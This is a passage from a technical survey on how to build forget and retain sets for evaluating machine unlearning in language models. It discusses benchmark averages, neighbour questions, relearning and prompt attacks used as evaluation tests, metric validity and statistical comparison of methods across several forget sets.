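Suppose that unlearning cuts accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects from 80% to 25%, the level of guessing, and leaves the others unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by

$$\frac{80-25}{57}\approx 0.96 \text{ points.}$$

If one subject fell 55 points and each of the other 56 gained one point, the average would rise by $(56-55)/57\approx0.02$ points. The 26.5-point drop in virology that RMU causes on Zephyr-7B lowers the 57-subject average by less than half a point.

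Much of the damage may also fall outside what MMLU tests. Peleg and colleagues made Ministral-3-3B forget four topics in turn. After unlearning with PDU, accuracy on a sample of about 2,000 MMLU questions rose from 65.3% to 67.0%, but accuracy on facts about the same person or thing as the forgotten topic fell from 38.7% to 18.7%. Accuracy also fell from 58.8% to 42.6% on the most distant related subjects, which the retain training data did not cover. GradDiff showed the same pattern, with MMLU accuracy almost unchanged and larger losses near the target.

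An average can also fail to show lost ability if the model already did badly on the test. In the sampling study, the score labelled MMLU was 12.4% before unlearning, close to the score expected from guessing on the harder, ten-option version that Bushipaka and colleagues cite. It stayed near that level in almost every run. They interpret this as stability, but a score already near chance could not have fallen much.

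A retention score is evidence only that the kinds of knowledge in the test survived. A steady MMLU score supports the claim that the model kept its broad exam knowledge, which some unlearning methods destroy. Testing whether unlearning was precise requires questions close to the target, preferably at several distances, because Peleg and colleagues found losses well beyond the nearest facts.

### RWKU's celebrities and their neighbours

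*RWKU* was one of the first large benchmarks to include such questions for real people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. Each task consists only of an instruction such as "forget Stephen King", with no forget or retain training data. They withheld retain data because a small sample that differs from the original training data could distort the model.

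The researchers found neighbours by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page, then filtering the linked subjects by popularity and with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those that Llama-3-8B could already answer. This produced 11,379 neighbour questions, some fill-in-the-blank and others ordinary questions. Because the model could answer them correctly before unlearning, a wrong answer afterwards is fairly clear evidence of a change.

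It is less clear whether the change is damage. Jin and colleagues argue that choosing people as targets gives unlearning a clear boundary. But they define neighbouring knowledge as closely related to the target and "not entirely contained" within it, so a fact can belong partly to both. Chang and Lee chose related people in a similar way. With Rowling as a forget target, one of their retain questions is about Emma Watson's first lead role, and the answer is "Harry Potter". The forget set also contains a question about the last Harry Potter book. A model that had thoroughly forgotten Rowling's work might well fail the question about Watson, and the benchmark would count this as collateral damage.

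Neighbour questions are still useful despite this objection, because many facts about a related person have nothing to do with the target, and losing those is clearly damage. But evaluators should separate these facts from shared ones before averaging the scores. SUITE partly does this by grading its questions by distance, though it relied on a language model with human corrections to do so.

Bushipaka and colleagues also object to the choice of celebrities. They argue that facts about celebrities are unusually hard to remove because the training data contains so much about them, whereas realistic requests would come from people with a moderate online presence. Krishnan and colleagues likewise found that frequent facts are harder to remove. Celebrities are a practical choice because most models have already learned about them, so researchers can skip the fine-tuning that TOFU needs. RWKU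 is therefore a fair test of removing widely known facts, but a poor guide to how well a method would handle an ordinary privacy request.

Results on RWKU also depend on how many people researchers remove at once. *RepSelect* removed the first ten people on the list together, while *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the same ten one at a time and averaged the results. Jin and colleagues had found that removing several people at once is much harder and can make the model collapse, so neighbour scores from the two setups are not comparable. Benchmarks also differ in whether they supply retain data. RWKU supplies none, while *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a dataset with 90,954 retain examples for 20 real people and 144 of their neighbours.

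### Comparing methods that use no retain data

Some methods are designed to work without retain data. SHRED limits damage by targeting only the most informative words. *CURaTE* (2026) is meant for deletion requests that a company must handle as they arrive, when there is no time to collect a suitable retain set. According to the paper, competing methods use 6,594 retain examples across four benchmarks, 3,800 of them from TOFU.

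That count probably overstates the burden. The original TOFU experiments used only part of that benchmark's retain set, and Ling and colleagues kept MMLU scores steady with 25 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text. Generic text is very easy to collect, but examples close to a particular target take more work, and a company would have to find new ones for each request.

Comparing a method that uses retain data with one that doesn't is fair only if the test doesn't favor the first method for having trained on the test questions. For example, if NPO trains on TOFU's retain pairs and the other method trains only on the forget pairs, NPO could score higher on the retain pairs just because it trained on them. It would be better to test both methods on retain questions that neither trained on, and to compare them at the same level of forgetting. The evaluator could also run NPO without its retain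 loss to see how much of its advantage comes from the retain data.

The retain loss does not always improve retention. When Peleg and colleagues searched for good settings, UNDIAL retained 32.2% without the retain loss and only 15.4% with it at full weight. UNDIAL forgot somewhat more with the loss, but the model could still answer direct or indirect questions about 56% of the target facts.

A method can also depend on retain data without training on them. If researchers use the retain test questions to choose its learning rate or stopping point, those questions influence the result, and that guidance would not be available for a real unlearning request.

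## Building and reporting representative forget and retain sets

Most researchers use a benchmark's forget and retain sets unchanged. This makes results comparable across papers, but it also makes every result depend on one draw of the data. Advice on building better sets is scattered, and most papers cover only a few of the steps. A workable order is to define the request, draw several forget sets, check what the model knows, separate training from testing, tune each method, and report results for each set.

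### The request, the population and the attacker

The evaluator should first write down what the unlearning is for. Thaker and colleagues recommend reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training points. If the aim is to stop a model from discussing a harmful topic, whether or not the training data contained it, they would call the task censorship or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of records "untraining". Because these labels conflict, a paper should describe its aim in a full sentence.

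The evaluator also needs a population of requests, such as "people with one Wikipedia article who ask a company to delete their personal details". Xu and colleagues want papers to specify the unit of a request, the order in which requests arrive and how far they overlap. They also want benchmarks to supply requests with boundaries that are already defined. For example, a request to remove a person's address does not necessarily cover all information about the street.

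Most unlearning papers do not describe the attacker they have in mind. Thaker and colleagues suggest four things to specify:

- **Questions.** The attacker may ask ordinary questions, choose the worst natural ones, or feed in arbitrary strings.
- **Weights.** The attacker may be able to download and retrain the model, or only query it through a company's interface.
- **Output.** The interface may return full probabilities or only text, and may limit the number of queries.
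- **Time.** The attacker may have kept a copy from before the unlearning and be able to compare the two.

A method built to withstand arbitrary strings may reasonably lose more utility than one built for ordinary users, so comparing the two without stating the assumed attacker is unfair. Thaker and colleagues add that a company can more realistically restrict access to the weights than control what people ask.

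### Several forget sets instead of one

Repeated runs of the same method can give very different results. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on image classifiers, ran each method with ten random seeds. With a randomly drawn forget set, random labelling left one classifier's accuracy on forget images an average of 48.9 points below the retrained reference's, with a standard deviation of 34.0. A single run could therefore have led to very different conclusions about the method. The seed also changed the starting weights, the order of the data and the randomness inside the method, so the forget set accounts for only part of this spread.

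*RULER* (2026) gives a better estimate of how much results vary with the examples drawn for the forget set. The experiments used five additional forget sets at each of three sizes for each of ten datasets, with a new reference model retrained for each set, for a total of 3,000 runs. On one of its measures, the standard deviation between draws reached 0.112 for forget sets of twelve examples or fewer but was at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. Individual GDPR requests, the kind that started the field, produce small forget sets, so results from a single draw are least reliable for them.

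Random sampling can miss hard cases if they are rare. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning results depend on how well the model has memorised the forget data and how far those data overlap with the retain set. An evaluator can group the candidates by both properties and draw several sets from each group. Splitting each property in two gives four groups, from obscure and isolated facts to famous and well-connected ones. For language models, the number of mentions in the training data can serve as a rough measure of familiarity, and the share of facts that also appear in the retain text can serve as a measure of overlap.

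With more than one forget set, an evaluator can check whether a ranking holds across them. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) ranked combinations of three training languages by how much knowledge remained after unlearning, then compared the rankings for two forget requests with no facts in common. The rank correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. Where the correlation was lowest, the two requests shared only one of their five best combinations. A reader who wants to choose the best option therefore needs to know how well the rankings agree at the top, as well as the overall correlation.

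### What the model knows beforehand

Before unlearning, the evaluator should ask the original model each forget test question several times, as *Confess What You Know* does, and count a fact as known only if the answers agree. Repetition also helps with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time on one attempt but only $(1/4)^3=1/64$ of the time on all three of three independent attempts with the options reshuffled.

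Removing questions that the model couldn't answer before unlearning makes the forgetting score easier to interpret, but it also changes which requests the forget set represents. If the model didn't know a third of the requested facts, the paper should report that fraction, because a real company would receive those requests too.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds checks that the model memorised the forget set, that the retain set contains no duplicates of it, that the scoring program measures correctness, and that the training code does what the paper describes. After fixing such problems, the experimenters evaluated 234 unlearned models. Among those that stayed usable, 78% moved closer to the retrained reference's scores, but 94% moved further from its internal activations. Matching the reference's scores on a set of questions is therefore evidence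 about behaviour on those questions, but weak evidence about what is left inside the model.

### Separate training data and test questions

Chew and colleagues split both the forget set and the retain set into non-overlapping training and test parts. Thaker and colleagues also recommend varying the format of the test questions and withholding at least one format from developers. They worry especially about filters, which developers can hardly design without looking at the test questions. But developers may not use a held-out set even when they have one. Thaker and colleagues found papers that reported success on the same PKU-SafeRLHF data used for training, although the benchmark provides a separate test set.

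Held-out formats matter because direct questions can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests for knowledge of a person or thing through indirect associations, without relying on the name. For Qwen3-8B, NPO with a KL penalty lowered word overlap on direct questions from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on the indirect questions fell only from 100% to 64.9%.

Even that 35-point fall overstates the forgetting, because accuracy on the benchmark's control questions also dropped by 24 points, from 100% to 75.8%. Subtracting this general damage leaves about 11 points specific to the target. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same method left accuracy at 35.0% on the indirect questions and 36.5% on the controls, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

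*Confess What You Know* makes the same subtraction with losses. If $\Delta\mathcal L$ is the rise in loss caused by unlearning, then

$$E_{\text{target}}=\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{requested}}-\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{retain}},\qquad E_{\text{spread}}=\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{omitted}}-\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first quantity measures how much the model forgets the requested facts beyond general damage. The second measures how far that forgetting spreads to facts about the same person that the request left out. In the TOFU experiment with incomplete requests, the second quantity stayed near zero. Both quantities depend on which retain questions are used, because the forgetting looks less specific when unlearning easily damages the model's answers to those questions.

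Changing the question format can also reverse a comparison between methods. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and NPO on 100 questions from each WMDP field. For each question, they searched for a string of text that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if the string was short enough. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods lowered the success rate slightly. When that letter had to be the model's most likely output, both lowered it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

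They recommend reporting a grid of results for each unlearning method in each test format. This follows from one of their two principles, "downstream task awareness", which means testing a model in the ways people will use it. For example, a hospital chatbot that only writes free text needs a test of its written answers far more than a multiple-choice test.

### Near, far and mixed retention tests

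Retain test questions should vary in how closely they relate to the forget target. Near questions cover subjects linked to the target, and evaluators should put facts that belong to both the forget and retain sets in a separate group. Far questions test general ability, with scores reported for each subject as well as the average. Mixed questions put forget and retain material in the same prompt, as in the paired questions and swapped answer options that Thaker and colleagues introduced. Evaluators should also give the mixed questions to the original model and, if there is one, a retrained reference model, because pairing two questions can lower a score without any unlearning.

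Xu and colleagues treat damage close to the target and loss of general ability as separate results, each with its own threshold. A method passes only if little enough of the target knowledge remains, general ability is high enough and other knowledge changes little enough, under every test condition the evaluator listed. They want evaluators to set the thresholds before seeing the results, and they don't allow an evaluator to turn a failure into a pass by dropping the component that failed.

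### Attacks that teach the answer

Many evaluations try to recover the forgotten material by fine-tuning the model again or by searching for a prompt that elicits it. In one experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five retain examples raised it back to 62.4%. The most obvious interpretation is that RMU did not remove the knowledge from the model.

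Feng and colleagues argue that such attacks can also add information. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and used some of them to fine-tune Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Training on 100 to 500 questions significantly raised accuracy on held-out questions about other authors, whom the model could not have known. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns shared by TOFU's forget and retain data. Alternatively, the model may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning does not prove that a model had kept the facts after unlearning.

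They make a similar argument about prompts. The Enhanced GCG attack searches for a 100-token string that raises accuracy when placed before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold roughly $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits. Answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. But 1,500 bits is only an upper limit, and the attackers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance of encoding the answers to the rest.

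In a second, more persuasive experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test questions and used seven of them to optimise a string on that copy. Adding the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not unlearned anything, so a gain of this size is not evidence of failed unlearning.

Their other principle, "minimal information injection", is that a test should add as little knowledge to the model as possible. They propose that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", though they admit that their own measures of it are crude. Xu and colleagues offer a more practical control. They apply the same fine-tuning to a reference model that was not trained on the subject, then compare the two models. If fine-tuning on five examples restores most of the unlearned model's accuracy but barely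 improves the reference model's, the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model.

### Whether the metric detects knowledge

A well-built forget set is of little use if the metric cannot detect whether its facts are present in a model. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics for this on the 60 models described earlier, all versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Half of the models had learned the invented facts in TOFU's forget set, in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions.

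A metric's separation score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen model that knew the facts higher than one that did not. There are $30\times30=900$ possible pairs, so the truth ratio's score of 0.95 means it ranked about 855 of them correctly. Word overlap (ROUGE) scored 0.79, so it ranked about 711 correctly.

A metric also needs to give a stable verdict. Dorna and colleagues took unlearned models that a metric had passed, discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility, and trained the rest on the forget data again. They compared how fast the metric rose in each model and in the retrained reference:

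$$R=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\text{rise in the retrained reference}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}}\right).$$

If the score rises by 0.2 in the reference and by 0.4 in the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model would have relearned twice as fast, which suggests that the metric missed something. A second test compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge, and checked whether the score jumped. The table gives five of the twelve metrics, and the best possible value for each is 1.

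| Metric | Separates the two groups | Stable under compression | Stable under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MinK, a test for training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete given the beginning, did best overall. Thaker and colleagues recommend using tests that detect training data to measure what remains after unlearning. MinK, one such test, separates the two groups well, but its poor stability is a reason not to use it alone. These values come from one small model and facts it learned by fine-tuning, so they may not hold for pre-trained knowledge. An evaluator with another kind of forget set could repeat the procedure with fewer models.

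### Tuning and the choice of forget data

Shared settings can decide which method wins, as they did for RMU and KL minimisation in GEMMU, so each method needs its own search for settings, with the same budget. Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 trials. They chose settings using only measures of memorisation and utility, because the privacy measures require a retrained reference and matching unseen data, which a developer would rarely have. The rule for choosing settings also affected the ranking, so a paper should report it.

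Researchers need to be just as open about their choice of curator. Jha and colleagues describe two legitimate kinds of comparison. In the first, the researcher varies the curator, the unlearning method or the model, and keeps the other two fixed. In the second, the curator and the method vary together, and the score applies to the pair. In their results with CleanSlate, the same forget sets looked almost useless under one method and highly effective under another, which shows why a comparison of methods holds only for the curator that supplied the data. Publishing the forget set, its size and the number of updates would let others repeat the comparison.

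### Comparing two methods on 5 or 25 sets

Suppose an evaluator runs methods A and B on the same $K$ forget sets and gives each run a combined score for forgetting and retention out of 100. Suppose also that A scores 4 points higher than B on average, and that the standard deviation of the difference across sets is 8 points. Using the same sets for both methods makes the difference less variable, because a set that is hard for both lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

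The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d\pm t_{K-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\bar d=4$, $s=8$, and $t_{K-1}$ is a multiplier from the $t$ distribution that shrinks as $K$ grows.

| Forget sets | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.58 | 2.78 | −5.9 to 13.9 |
| 25 | 1.60 | 2.06 | 0.7 to 7.3 |

With 5 sets, the data are consistent with a large advantage for A, no difference, or a moderate advantage for B. With 25 sets, the interval excludes zero, though A's lead could still be less than one point. A new study planned with 25 sets would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference were 4 points. It would need about 34 sets to raise that chance to four in five. The calculation assumes that the sets are independent, so 25 sets that reuse the same few authors contain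 less information than it implies.

Now suppose that 20 of the 25 sets have little overlap with the retain data and 5 have a lot. A leads by 7 points on the first kind and trails by 8 on the second. The overall average is still

$$\frac{20\times7+5\times(-8)}{25}=4.$$

A paper that reported only this average would recommend A to everyone, even a company whose requests mostly concern well-connected facts. If 60% of requests concerned such facts, the expected difference would be $0.4\times7+0.6\times(-8)=-2$, and B would be better. The two methods break even when about 47% of requests (7 in 15) concern well-connected facts.

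A paper should report the result for every set, and the result for the worst stratum alongside the mean. Xu and colleagues also call for reporting the distribution across targets and the risk in its tail. The evaluator should define the strata before looking at the results, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find a reversal by chance. Each stratum also needs its own uncertainty interval, because the worst of several noisy averages tends to look worse than it is.

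Repeated runs on each set need some thought too. If an evaluator trains $I$ starting models and runs unlearning $J$ times on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{IJ}.$$

In a hypothetical experiment where the standard deviation is 6 points between starting models and 3 points between unlearning runs, ten runs on one starting model give a standard error of about 6.1, while one run on each of ten starting models gives about 2.1. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that the starting model was usually the larger source of variation in experiments with image classifiers, though random labelling was an exception. Researchers cannot repeat the original training of a large language model, but they can repeat the fine-tuning run that adds facts such as those in TOFU.

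### Conclusions that each kind of set permits

No forget set can support every claim that researchers make about unlearning. The table below includes one kind not yet discussed, sequences of random noise, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) plants in the training data and then tries to unlearn. Its test statistic follows a standard normal distribution for any model not trained on the noise and has a positive mean for a model that was, so an evaluator can test for removal without a retrained reference model.

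| Set | A good result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts added by fine-tuning | The method undoes a recent, fully listed addition | Removal of pre-trained knowledge |
| Planted noise | The test finds no trace of those sequences | Removal of facts connected to others |
| Facts about real people | The model no longer gives those facts in the tested formats | How much a retrained model would still know |
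| Proxy questions for a hazard | The model does worse on that exam | How much help an attacker could still get |
| Passages from protected works | The model recites those passages less | Loss of other copies, paraphrases and style |
| Sets chosen as the worst case | Robustness to that kind of failure | How often methods fail on ordinary requests |
| Several draws from a stated population | An average for that population, with its uncertainty | Results for a different mix of requests |
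| Near retain questions | Little damage close to the target | General ability |
| Far retain questions | General ability survived | Damage close to the target |

### Cost, unknown requests and formal guarantees

Testing on many forget sets takes a lot of computation. Eight methods with 27 settings each take 216 runs on one forget set, and tuning them again on each of 25 sets would take 5,400. An evaluator could instead tune on three development sets and run only the chosen settings on 25 others, which takes $3\times216+8\times25=848$ runs. That is still a lot for a large model, and each set may also need its own retrained reference. Shrinking the forget sets would save little computation, because the small subsets that matched full ones on WMDP needed just as many updates. A group that can run only five sets can still publish useful results if it reports the interval and does not claim that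 one method is best.

A harder problem is that nobody has a representative sample of real deletion requests, because the companies that receive them do not usually publish them. Any population an evaluator defines is therefore partly a guess. Reporting results for each stratum makes the guess less important, because readers can apply their own weights. In the invented example, a company only needs to know whether its share of high-overlap requests is above or below 47%. This works only if the strata include the properties that affect the results, and an evaluator may miss some of them.

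Some researchers think no amount of testing will be enough. Thaker and colleagues conclude that reliable unlearning where privacy is critical will need formal guarantees. They recommend work on exact methods, which split a model into parts that a developer can retrain quickly, and on differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any record can affect the model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ records, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is about 1.1 for one record but about 22,000 for 100 records, which is no protection in practice. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help but usually makes the model worse, and Thaker and colleagues hope for less demanding definitions of unlearning.

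For record deletion, a proof is better than a benchmark score because a finite list of questions cannot rule out a prompt that nobody tried. But a proof about deleting $D_f$ covers only the records in $D_f$. If a song's lyrics also appear in a news report and a programming answer that the curator missed, the proof can hold and the model can still reproduce the lyrics. When the aim is to remove a subject or suppress an output, someone still has to choose the examples that define it and test whether they were well chosen.
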